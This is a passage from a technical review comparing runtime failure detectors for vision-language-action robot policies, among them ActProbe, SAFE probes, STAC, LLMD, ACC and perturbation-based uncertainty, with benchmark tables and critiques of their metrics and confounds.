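| SAFE-MLP, temporal difference | Hidden states | 65.7 / 52.8 | 76.6 / 60.7 | 74.8 / 70.4 | 71.3 / 64.7 | 73.7 |
| logpZO, action version | Actions | 57.7 / 52.6 | 73.1 / 58.3 | 70.7 / 67.2 | 68.6 / 65.5 | 73.8 |
| STAC-Single | Actions | – | 65.3 / 65.2 | 62.3 / 66.0 | 73.6 / 73.8 | 77.7 |
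| ActProbe | Actions, time, task description | 76.3 / **73.8** | **80.1** / **71.4** | 70.0 / **73.8** | **77.4** / **76.3** | **82.7** |

On seen tasks, ActProbe averages 77.3 and SAFE-MLP 76.2, and a hidden-state probe leads on OpenVLA and on the shorter π₀.₅ tasks. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averages 73.8 and SAFE-MLP 64.8. The temporal-difference target doesn't close this gap. It raised SAFE-LSTM's score on three of the four unseen splits but lowered it by almost 11 points on π₀.₅.

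On unseen π₀ tasks, ActProbe is 12.5 points ahead of SAFE-MLP, but on π₀.₅ it is only 0.7 points ahead of SAFE-LSTM. The π₀.₅ result is effectively a tie, because ActProbe's results for three of the policies differ by up to 3.3 points between the main table and an appendix.

### A real robot and two retests

Huang and colleagues also ran GR00T on a Unitree humanoid, after training both the policy and the detectors in simulation with a different robot. The humanoid had to put a pear or a milk carton into a dish, with 12 trials for each object. They ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards, using thresholds from simulation. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised no alarm in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of the 24 trials, SAFE-MLP in 5 and STAC-Single in 1.

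None of these results is good. In any 24 trials, either a detector that always raises an alarm or one that never does will be right at least 12 times, because the first is right in every failure and the second in every success. Huang and colleagues do not report how many trials succeeded, but STAC-Single is unlikely to have been wrong 23 times unless nearly all trials ended the same way, probably in failure, since the robot was unfamiliar. If nearly all of them failed, a detector that always raised an alarm would have been right almost every time.

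*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, September 2026) retrained ActProbe and the SAFE probes on 1,400 OpenVLA rollouts with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction, holding out one of ten tasks at a time. After 30 executed actions, ActProbe had a ROC-AUC of 76.0, SAFE-MLP 72.9 and SAFE-LSTM 68.7. After 60 actions, the figures were 81.3, 80.6 and 74.1. Every rollout was still running at both points, so rollout length can't explain the result. ActProbe led both times, but its lead over SAFE-MLP shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7.

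Podolinsky and colleagues found the opposite in November 2026. They counted an alarm only if it came no later than the moment when the failure became apparent, as annotated from video. Their metric is the area under the curve of timely detections against false alarms, for false-alarm rates up to 40 percent. A perfect detector scores 100, and a random number drawn at the start of each rollout would score 20. On unseen tasks they measured:

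| Score | π₀.₅, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-X: new tasks | GR00T, LIBERO-X: new combinations | GR00T, LIBERO-X: new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 |

LIBERO-X has many more tasks than LIBERO-10, and half of the LIBERO-10 rollouts here had a partly blocked camera view. ActProbe scored below both SAFE probes everywhere, and usually below STAC, which needs no training. It scored only 12 to 20 even on seen LIBERO-X tasks, so poor generalisation can't be the main reason for its low scores. Its alarms probably came too late, which would fit a score that rises with elapsed time.

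The kinds of failure may also matter. In 37 percent of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot acted on the wrong object, which it can do with steady movements of ordinary size. Podolinsky and colleagues also tuned ActProbe less, trying 12 configurations of each SAFE probe but only the published recipe for ActProbe.

### Signal, supervision and language

Unlike earlier action-based scores, ActProbe is trained on failures and takes the task description as input. It also uses different signals. Some of its advantage over hidden-state probes doesn't depend on training, since STAC-Single, an untrained action-based score, beat all four SAFE probes on unseen tasks with π₀ and GR00T, though not with π₀.₅.

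Huang and colleagues tested some of ActProbe's components separately on π₀.₅ in RoboCasa. Without any training, the squared distance between resampled chunks had a first-quarter ROC-AUC of 61.1 on seen tasks and 68.4 on unseen ones. Training an MLP on that distance changed the figures only to 62.5 and 68.2. Using the overlap between successive chunks instead gave 64.3 and 70.5, and the complete ActProbe reached 69.7 and 72.1. On unseen tasks, the choice of distance mattered more than training. Replacing ActProbe's squared distance with the MMD from STAC lowered the result to 66.3, and using the entropy from FIPER lowered it to 62.7.

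The task description made a larger difference. For GR00T, Huang and colleagues trained a probe on each category of task and then removed or swapped the description:

| Task category | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe, no description | ActProbe, correct description | ActProbe, description from another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 68.5 | 61.2 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
| Turning appliances on or off | 72.5 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 70.9 |
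| Opening | 70.4 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 49.1 |
| Coffee | 77.4 | 62.8 | 82.3 | 40.0 |
| Closing | 39.6 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 |

Without a description, ActProbe averages 67.3 and SAFE-MLP 65.7. This small lead depends on the closing tasks, where SAFE-MLP did worse than guessing. SAFE-MLP leads by 72.2 to 68.0 over the other four categories. ActProbe's average over all five categories rises to 76.8 with the correct description. These results don't show that action signals alone are better than hidden states.

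Huang and colleagues intend the task description to tell the network which movements are normal for the task, since opening a door may need larger movements than placing a cup. But the description could also help by revealing which tasks the policy usually fails. If the ROC-AUC pools rollouts from several tasks, a detector gains from knowing each task's failure rate even if it can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one within a task. Computing ROC-AUC separately for each task would remove that gain.

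Giving a detector the task description can also make it worse on new tasks. When Zhu and colleagues added an embedding of the instruction to a logistic regression on action statistics, ROC-AUC on held-out tasks fell from 77.5 to 65.7. With only nine training tasks, the regression could probably use the embedding to memorise which tasks fail. ActProbe compresses the embedding to 16 numbers, which may limit this memorisation.

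### Whether scene appearance explains the gap

Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small probe learns what failures look like in particular scenes. This contradicts the premise of *SAFE* that probes can learn signs of failure common to all tasks. The drop from seen to unseen tasks fits their explanation. It averaged 11.7 points for SAFE-MLP and 2.1 for ActProbe over the four policies.

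The number of inputs could also produce this pattern. ActProbe takes three numbers per step, while one OpenVLA hidden state has 4,096, so a probe trained on hidden states can memorise the training tasks much more easily. Another ablation by Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added the position and velocity of the robot's hand to ActProbe's inputs, its first-quarter ROC-AUC on unseen tasks fell from 73.0 to 62.6 on OpenVLA and from 73.3 to 68.9 on GR00T, but stayed at 74.7 on π₀. The six extra inputs don't describe how the scene looks, yet they reduced generalisation on two of the three policies.

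Hidden states can also transfer well if a detector uses fewer dimensions. Zhu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over time, compressed them to 32 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which reached 83.4 on held-out tasks after 60 actions. The same kind of model fitted to action statistics reached 79.1. Both models also received a prediction of how the scene had changed. But all the tasks in this set involve putting a black bowl on a plate, so the held-out tasks look much like the seen ones.

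If appearance is the problem, training on more varied scenes should help. Rajaprakash and colleagues added rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training data of SAFE probes. ROC-AUC improved clearly in three of four settings, but hardly at all for π₀ on the real robot. The extra rollouts also added failures, which were scarce. For π₀ in simulation, they raised the number of failed rollouts from 16 to 31, so the improvement may have come from having more failures rather than more varied scenes.

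Another approach is to extract only movement information from the hidden states. *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes probes that predict the direction of the robot's action from a VLA's activations. The probes' confidence was the strongest failure signal in that study, and a comparison with probes trained on random labels indicated that the direction labels mattered. If such a signal lost less accuracy on unseen tasks than a probe on the full hidden state, that would support Huang and colleagues' explanation.

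A more direct test would keep the movement fixed and change only the scene. Researchers could replay recorded rollouts in simulation with new textures and lighting, run the policy's network on the new images without executing its actions, and compare the hidden-state scores with the originals. If appearance drives the scores, they should change even though the movement is the same. Testing familiar tasks in new scenes separately from new tasks in familiar scenes would also help, because the unseen-task splits so far change both at once.

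## June 2026: last-layer distance against plan consistency on finetuned models

Seligmann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared an embedding-based score, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), with an action-based one, action chunk consistency (ACC). Both need no failed rollouts and take almost no extra computation. ACC separated failures from successes better on average, but LLMD often raised alarms earlier. The ranking depended heavily on the policy. In simulation, STAC was nearly perfect on one model and the worst score on the other.

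### A distance with the starting noise held fixed

The last layer of a flow-matching policy holds one feature vector for each future action in the chunk. These vectors also depend on the flow time s and on the half-finished action, which LLMD therefore has to hold fixed. At most flow times no single value would suit every observation, because a half-finished grasp looks different from a half-finished push. At s = 0, however, the half-finished action is pure noise whatever the robot sees. Seligmann and colleagues therefore draw one noise sample a₀* and use it for every observation:

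f*(o) = f(o, s = 0, a₀*).

This takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with action sampling. The score follows in three steps:

1. After finetuning, run the policy's network over all the training demonstrations and store f*(o).
2. For each position i in the chunk, compute the mean μᵢ and the covariance Σᵢ of the stored vectors, adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of Σᵢ so that it can be inverted.
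3. At runtime, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance at each position and take the largest:

LLMD = maxᵢ (f*(o)ᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (f*(o)ᵢ − μᵢ).

One unusual position is enough to raise the score.

### Disagreement relative to the size of the movement

ACC compares one old chunk with one new chunk where they overlap, as STAC-Single and ActProbe's consistency error do. The difference is that ACC divides the disagreement by how far the robot's hand is about to move, since a given mismatch matters more in a slow, precise motion than in a fast one. For each axis d of the hand's position, let v_d be the range of positions that the new chunk covers within the overlap, or a fixed minimum v_min if the range is smaller. The raw score is

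rₜ = ⅓ Σ_d (1/v_d) · mean|old − new|,

where the mean runs over the overlapping time steps. If the two plans differ by 1 cm along an axis on which the hand will move 10 cm, that axis has a relative disagreement of 0.1. If the hand will move only 2 cm, it is 0.5. The minimum keeps the score from exploding when the robot is nearly still.

ACC ignores rotation and the gripper. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly advises that STAC can work better without noisy or discrete action components.

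ACC smooths its score as sₜ = 0.9·sₜ₋₁ + 0.1·rₜ, so the score takes seven replanning steps to cover half of a lasting jump in disagreement. A single change of plan therefore rarely triggers an alarm, but the score also rises slowly during real failures.

### AUCPDT, a measure of accuracy and timing

Seligmann and colleagues also introduced a metric that does not depend on one threshold. The penalized detection time (PDT) of a failed rollout is its detection time, and a missed failure counts as 1, as in *SAFE*. Lowering the threshold reduces the average PDT, but usually also reduces precision, the share of flagged rollouts that really fail. AUCPDT is the area under this trade-off:

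1. Compute the precision and the average PDT at every threshold.
2. Discard thresholds for which another threshold is at least as good on both and better on one.
3. Sort the rest by precision P and add up (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁)·PDTₖ, from the policy's failure rate to a precision of 1.

A lower AUCPDT is better. Suppose half of all rollouts fail. Flagging every rollout at the first step gives a precision of 0.5 and a PDT of 0, where the sum starts. If a stricter threshold gives a precision of 0.8 at a PDT of 0.3, and another gives 1.0 at 0.6, AUCPDT is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.21. A detector that can only flag everything or nothing gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the worst possible value. Hypervolume, Huang and colleagues' metric, rewards that detector.

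The worst AUCPDT value always equals the policy's success rate, so raw values are not comparable between tasks. Dividing by the success rate makes the values comparable and gives the average PDT over the whole precision range.

The second metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR), where recall is the share of failures caught. Here higher is better, and a random score has an AUCPR about equal to the failure rate.

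### Two models, six real tasks and LIBERO-Plus

The policies were π₀.₅, with 3.6 billion parameters, and X-VLA, with 0.9 billion. For the real robot, Seligmann and colleagues finetuned both on 100 demonstrations per task:

- Blocks: stack one small block on another.
- Drawer: open a drawer, put all the red cubes in it and close it.
- Cups: put any cup into another that fits.
- Kitchen: move a carrot from a pan to a lidded pot, then put the pan in the sink.
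- Stack T: stand one T-shaped object upright and place a second on top.
- Mixer: put the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer.

Most tasks had about 80 rollouts per model, of which roughly 30 to 50 used changed scenes, such as new colours, extra objects or unusual positions. The task remained possible in every changed scene. The simulation tests used LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to four LIBERO task suites, with about 2,400 rollouts per suite. The main text names the official LIBERO checkpoints as the policies, but an appendix describes finetuning on LIBERO-Plus data. This discrepancy matters for LLMD because the training data determine which scenes count as familiar.

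The baselines were ACE, STAC and the diffusion loss, adapted to flow matching, each with 32 samples per step. ACE's cell size had to be tuned separately for each model, and the best value for the real robot was 50 times smaller on X-VLA than on π₀.₅.

All real rollouts ran to the timeout, even after a success, so that their length could not reveal the outcome. *The Gate, Not the Cache* (2026), a study of speeding up VLAs by skipping tokens, shows how much length can distort a score. It measured the disagreement between a chunk and a new one requested halfway through its execution. Averaged over whole rollouts, this disagreement had a ROC-AUC of 0.80, but failures lasted 35 chunks and successes typically 17 to 19. After controlling for length, the ROC-AUC was 0.26 to 0.44, worse than guessing.

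### Results in simulation

The averages over the four LIBERO-Plus suites were:

| Score | X-VLA, AUCPR | X-VLA, AUCPDT | π₀.₅, AUCPR | π₀.₅, AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | **1.00** | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | **0.75** | 0.46 |
| LLMD | 0.87 | **0.20** | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ACE | 0.82 | **0.20** | 0.73 | **0.43** |
| Diffusion loss | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Uninformative score | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

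The last row follows from the success rates. π₀.₅ failed less than half as often as X-VLA, so high precision was harder to reach with any score, and STAC's 0.45 is still well above chance. But the order also changed, with STAC falling from first to last and ACE rising from fourth to second.

On X-VLA, STAC identified nearly every failure but had the worst AUCPDT. Its average PDT divided by the success rate was about 0.49, compared with 0.31 for LLMD.

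Short chunks may have contributed to STAC's fall. The paper lists a chunk length of 5 for π₀.₅ and 20 for X-VLA, which would leave STAC little overlap to compare on π₀.₅. However, ACC depends on the same overlap and had the highest AUCPR on that model. Rollout length may also have mattered, because Seligmann and colleagues describe running to the timeout only for the real robot. If successful simulated rollouts stopped early, that would help a running total such as STAC's, but it should have helped on both models.

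With thresholds calibrated on 100 successes per suite, ACC's balanced accuracy averaged 0.88 on X-VLA and 0.87 on π₀.₅. LLMD's averages were probably 0.77 and 0.83. The published table lists those two values under STAC, but the STAC and LLMD columns appear to be swapped. With the columns as printed, an alarm triggered by either ACC or LLMD would catch fewer failures than LLMD alone, which is impossible.

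### Results on the real robot

Each cell gives AUCPR and then AUCPDT. The failure rate is the AUCPR of a random score.

| Task | Model | Failure rate | STAC | ACE | Diffusion loss | ACC | LLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.32 | 0.84 / 0.28 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.26 |
| Blocks | π₀.₅ | 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.95 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.31 |
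| Drawer | X-VLA | 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.23 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.33 | 0.90 / 0.19 |
| Drawer | π₀.₅ | 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.45 |
| Cups | X-VLA | 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.27 | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.33 |
| Cups | π₀.₅ | 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.52 |
| Kitchen | X-VLA | 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.21 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.20 |
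| Kitchen | π₀.₅ | 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.95 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.99 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 0.33 |
| Stack T | X-VLA | 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.09 | 0.97 / 0.08 |
| Stack T | π₀.₅ | 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.13 | 0.95 / 0.12 | 0.95 / 0.10 |
| Mixer | X-VLA | 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.34 | 0.93 / 0.16 | 0.95 / 0.14 | 0.97 / 0.14 | 0.98 / 0.11 |
| Mixer | π₀.₅ | 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.24 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.28 | 0.77 / 0.28 |

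ACC beats LLMD on AUCPR in seven of the 12 rows, and LLMD beats ACC in three. They are about even on AUCPDT, where ACC wins five rows and LLMD wins six. The ablation table gives ACC lower AUCPDT values for X-VLA, 0.20 on Kitchen and 0.11 on Mixer, which would turn two of LLMD's wins into ties. ACC has its clearest lead on Blocks, and LLMD has its clearest lead on Drawer.

STAC's results on the real robot are the reverse of those in simulation. It was useful with π₀.₅, but on five of the six X-VLA tasks its AUCPDT is the worst possible and its AUCPR is below chance. A score that was nearly perfect on X-VLA in simulation is unlikely to lose all its value on a real arm, so the set-up may be the cause. The sixth task, Cups, is the only one with X-VLA that has a listed overlap of 20 actions instead of 10. X-VLA predicts 30 actions and executed 10 on every task, so the overlap should have been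 20 throughout.

Seligmann and colleagues suggest that ACC beats STAC because it compares new plans only with the plan the robot followed, so its score doesn't rise, as STAC's does, when a policy settles on one of several good options. This should help ACC most on Cups, where the demonstrations covered every possible pairing, but STAC scored slightly higher there on both models (0.98 to 0.97 and 0.61 to 0.60).

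The published confidence intervals come from three random seeds on the same rollouts, so they leave out the uncertainty from having only about 80 rollouts. They do show that LLMD's performance can depend heavily on the noise sample a₀*, the only thing that changed between seeds. For π₀.₅ on Kitchen, the interval for LLMD's AUCPR runs from 0.41 to 0.82. Anyone deploying LLMD would have to check several noise samples.

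A good AUCPR also did not guarantee a usable alarm. With 20 calibration successes and a false-alarm target of 5 percent, the conformal threshold is the highest score reached in any of the 20 runs, so one unusual success can set it too high. With this threshold, LLMD caught only 7 percent of X-VLA's failures and 3 percent of π₀.₅'s on Blocks, while ACC caught 47 and 82 percent. On Drawer with X-VLA, LLMD caught 96 percent and ACC caught 40 percent.

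### Which design choices mattered

Using a separate mean and covariance for each chunk position, instead of one pair for all positions, improved LLMD on every task with usable figures. On Kitchen with X-VLA, AUCPR rose from 0.67 to 1.00. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the vectors carry position-dependent information left over from earlier layers and that the final linear layer discards it.

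The type of distance made little difference. They trained RND and logpZO on the same fixed-noise features and averaged over the six real tasks:

| Score on the same features | X-VLA, AUCPR / AUCPDT | π₀.₅, AUCPR / AUCPDT | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMD | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 70 min |
| RND | 0.92 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.35 | 153 min |
| logpZO | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.76 / 0.33 | 183 min |

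When RND instead used features with random noise from all flow times, its AUCPR on π₀.₅ fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The feature extraction method therefore mattered far more than the scoring model. In FAIL-Detect, by contrast, logpZO and RND had clearly beaten a plain distance in simulation.

Dividing by the range of motion helped ACC most on X-VLA in simulation, where AUCPR on the LIBERO-10 suite rose from 0.75 to 0.96. The gains were small on the real robot, and the division lowered AUCPR from 0.90 to 0.83 on Drawer with X-VLA. Without the division, ACC would have matched LLMD's AUCPR on Drawer, but its AUCPDT would still have been 0.33 against LLMD's 0.19.

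### Running costs and data requirements

On an RTX 5090 graphics card, computing both scores lengthened a planning step from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π₀.₅. The three baselines were too slow to run live, so Seligmann and colleagues computed them from recordings.

LLMD needs about an hour of preparation per task and access to the finetuning data, which the supplier of a policy might not release, while ACC needs neither. ACC performed worse as the overlap between chunks shrank, but it still gave some signal when chunks shared only one action.

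### Similar distances in other studies

*SentryVLA* uses the Mahalanobis distance of π₀'s hidden state at the first denoising step, a score closely related to LLMD. Its reference data can be demonstrations or successful rollouts, so it would not need the finetuning data. On 600 LIBERO-Object rollouts, the distance had a ROC-AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.884 for the best of three scores for unsteady actions. On 240 rollouts of a real UR5 arm, the distance had a ROC-AUC of 0.912. In trials near the edge of the robot's workspace, pausing the robot based on this distance cut emergency stops from 20 in 20 trials to 4.

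A second test in *SentryVLA* used a distance fitted only on normal behaviour, whereas all the distances in *SAFE* used failed rollouts. On unseen tasks from four LIBERO suites, this distance averaged 0.71 and SAFE-MLP 0.69. The distance scored 0.97 on LIBERO-Object but only 0.58 on LIBERO-Spatial, where no other detector did better.

Park and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis distance against STAC and ACE on three policies, though their distance also used failure embeddings. Balanced accuracy in percent, on seen and then unseen tasks, was:

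| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π₀, LIBERO-10 | π₀.₅, VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.0 / 51.3 | 78.8 / 63.4 | 63.7 / 61.1 |
| STAC | 66.5 / 62.4 | 61.9 / 49.0 | 61.5 / 59.1 |
| ACE | 60.7 / 60.4 | 67.2 / 60.9 | 59.6 / 59.1 |

The distance was clearly best on seen π₀ tasks, roughly level with the others on π₀.₅, and close to chance on unseen OpenVLA tasks. Like *SAFE*, *FailureSpot* (2026) found that π₀-FAST often moves erratically and OpenVLA often stalls, and it added that π₀ tends to repeat unsuccessful grasps. On OpenVLA, STAC matched the distance on seen tasks and beat it by 11 points on unseen ones, even though stalling should be hard for STAC to detect. The distance fell behind on the unseen tasks because its stored embeddings did not carry over to them, a problem that Seligmann and colleagues' per-task finetuning largely avoids.

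## Mid to late 2026: perturbed weights, attention entropy and probes under controlled shift

From June 2026 on, several groups tested failure scores after deliberately moving objects, blocking cameras, rewording instructions or giving the robot unfamiliar tasks. A new action-based score, which makes small random changes to the policy's weights, had the best average result in simulation, but an embedding-based novelty score beat it on a real robot. Trained probes lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. They also lost accuracy when scenes and instructions changed, and training them on such changes restored only part of it.

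### Disagreement between slightly altered models

When a policy samples very different chunks for one scene, the demonstrators may simply have done the task in several ways. Yousung Lee and Dongsoo Har wanted a score that measures what the policy has not learned. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they start from a standard way of splitting the variance of an action a when the policy's weights θ are themselves uncertain:

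Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | θ)].

The first term is the spread that remains under any one set of weights, for example because there are two good routes around an obstacle. The second is the disagreement between different sets of weights that are plausible given the training data. These sets should agree in situations the demonstrations covered well and may differ elsewhere. Drawing several chunks from one policy mainly measures the first term. An ensemble of separately trained policies measures the second, but requires training and storing several copies of a very large model.

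Lee and Har approximate the ensemble without training. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), works as follows:

1. Take a weight matrix W with d inputs, draw two random matrices A and B with 64 columns each, and set W′ = W + (σ/√d)·ABᵀ. The number σ controls the size of the change. The product ABᵀ has a rank of at most 64, so it takes little memory.
2. Make four altered versions of the policy this way and keep them fixed for the whole rollout.
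3. At each planning step, give the original and the altered policies the same observation and the same starting noise. Compute the variance of each predicted action component across the five versions, and average it over the chunk.
4. Average the last five values to get the failure score.

The robot executes only the original policy's actions. In π₀.₅, the changes affect the vision-language part but not the action generator, so the score measures how much the planned actions would change if the policy interpreted the scene slightly differently. PFD is an action-based score, but unlike the others, it needs access to the policy's weights.

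Fixing the noise only partly removes the effect of varied demonstrations. If a scene allows two routes, a small weight change may make the same starting noise produce the other route, which raises the score even though the policy has learned both. PFD also needs some failed rollouts, because Lee and Har chose σ by how well the score detected failures under ordinary conditions. The best σ for π₀.₅ was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. At 0.3, ROC-AUC on the real robot fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

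### Results on π₀.₅

The simulated test used LIBERO-PRO, which changes the object positions, the surroundings or the objects' appearance in four LIBERO suites. That gives 12 test sets of 500 rollouts each. On the real robot, a policy finetuned on 50 demonstrations with a green cup had to put a black cup in a box. Results are in percent:

| Score | Moved objects, ROC-AUC | New surroundings, ROC-AUC | New object appearance, ROC-AUC | All simulated sets, ROC-AUC / balanced accuracy | Real robot, ROC-AUC / balanced accuracy |
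|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 59.6 | 68.9 | 58.9 | 62.5 / 56.8 | 82.2 / 73.3 |
| RND | 72.3 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 73.6 / 63.0 | **94.8 / 90.8** |
| ACE | 76.5 | **87.4** | 88.9 | 84.3 / 70.6 | 71.6 / 72.5 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 77.4 | 78.6 | 88.3 | 81.4 / 71.2 | 80.3 / 80.0 |
| PFD | **83.6** | 84.3 | **91.9** | **86.6 / 76.0** | 86.2 / 82.5 |

The cleanest comparison is with the variance of sampled actions, which uses the same formula and number of chunks but varies the noise instead of the weights. PFD had the higher ROC-AUC in all 12 sets. Compared with ACE, PFD was higher in six sets and lower in six. Most of PFD's average lead over ACE comes from the LIBERO-Object suite with moved objects, where PFD scored 64.0 and ACE 42.8. Without that set, PFD averages 88.6 and ACE 88.0.

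Lee and Har also tested ACE with settings that its developers had not chosen. In FIPER, ACE worked best with a 45-step window and a separate threshold for each step, whereas Lee and Har gave every score a 5-step window and a constant threshold. They drew only five samples, which limits the entropy to 2.3 bits per action. ACE might therefore have done better with its original settings, though more samples would have required more computation.

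The embedding-based scores, RND and PCA-kmeans, also differed from their original versions. They used the last-layer features of the action tokens, averaged over the chunk, instead of an observation embedding. Seligmann and colleagues had found that RND on π₀.₅ performed much worse when the noise in such features varied, and Lee and Har do not mention holding it fixed for these baselines. Lee and Har included no consistency score because the robot executed every chunk to the end, and no token entropy because π₀.₅ has no token probabilities.

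Lee and Har suggest that RND won on the real robot because unfamiliar embeddings coincide with failure more often in a single, constrained task. All 50 test rollouts used the black cup, so its colour alone can't have separated the 20 failures from the 30 successes. RND may have reacted to unusual positions of the hand or cup after a mistake. Its balanced accuracy implies that it flagged at most 4 of the 30 successes, even though its threshold came from rollouts with the green cup. So novelty scores don't always raise false alarms when an object looks different.

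### Attention entropy

Attention, another internal signal, is the set of weights a transformer policy assigns to image and language tokens when it plans each action. It describes neither the scene nor the finished action. If pᵢ is the share of the weight on token i, the attention entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and highest when the weight is spread evenly.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) computes this entropy for each action in a chunk to decide how much of the chunk to execute. The first actions attend mainly to a few language tokens. Later actions attend more to image tokens and spread their attention more widely, so the entropy rises along the chunk until it levels off. A failure score based on attention entropy would have to compare actions at the same position in the chunk, or it would partly measure how far ahead each action is.

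High entropy also need not mean that the policy is failing. *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that summaries of π₀.₅'s attention over image tokens were weaker failure signals than the confidence of the action-direction probes described earlier. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* tested three vision-language models that answer questions about images and do not control robots. Over more than 50,000 samples, the spatial structure of attention had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (R about 0.001), while agreement between sampled answers had a correlation of 0.43. The models needed their attention to answer well, so a signal can be essential to a model without revealing its mistakes. Robot policies may behave differently, but these results give little reason to prefer attention entropy to hidden-state probes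 or sampled actions.

### Probes trained on the steps before a failure

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 751 of 1,400 rollouts with shifted inputs succeeded, so a detector that only recognised the shift would have raised many false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) therefore trained probes to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

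The experiment used OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks and changed only the camera image. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 percent. Automatic rules logged a failure when the robot took the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If no rule applied, the timeout counted as the moment of failure. A logistic regression on the activations of one layer then learned to separate the last 20 steps before the failure from much earlier steps and from successful rollouts.

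| Score | Covered image, ROC-AUC | Shifted camera image, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, layer 16 | 97.2 | 68.9 |
| Direction from average success to average failure, layer 16 | 65.4 | 63.5 |
| Action disagreement under small image changes | 49.6 | – |

Both activation scores were trained on rollouts with the covered image, and the test used the last 15 steps before failure. When the camera image was shifted instead, the logistic probe lost most of its lead over the much simpler direction. Even its result on the covered image is hard to interpret, because training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. The steps before a failure also come late in a rollout, so the probe's score may partly reflect how far the task has progressed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge both problems. A baseline that used only elapsed time would show how much of the result is due to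 task progress.

The action-based baseline is not one of the published failure scores, and unlike the usual test, this one ranked steps only within failed rollouts. An action score that stayed high throughout every failed rollout would do no better than chance, even if it separated failed from successful rollouts perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence about which family detects failures better.

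A third condition with altered colours produced no failures in 100 rollouts, so it could not test the probe. This is puzzling because the same policy failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images.

The best probe also raised an average of 3.3 warnings per rollout with unaltered images. Some of these may have been correct, since many of those rollouts failed. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, so about 5 percent of steps exceed it however good the probe is.

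Podolinsky and colleagues tested other ways of labelling the steps before a failure. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a recurrent probe trained to treat the whole run-up to a failure as a warning sign and to ignore everything afterwards. On LIBERO-X, it detected failures in time more often with these labels than with labels that marked only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure or, as in *SAFE*, every step of a failed rollout. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the failure times from the videos, at a cost of about one cent per failed rollout.

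### How much accuracy probes lose on new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues also made the test tasks less and less like the training tasks. The mildest split holds out individual tasks, the next holds out combinations of familiar skills and objects, and the last holds out a whole skill, such as pushing a button. For GR00T, the table gives the area under their curve of timely detections on seen and then unseen tasks, rounded to whole numbers. Chance is about 20.

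| Score | New tasks | New combinations | New skills | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 68 / 40 | 67 / 47 | 68 / 39 | 48 / 26 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 65 / 40 | 65 / 41 | 63 / 30 | 45 / 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70 / 31 | 64 / 22 | 71 / 16 | 43 / 20 |
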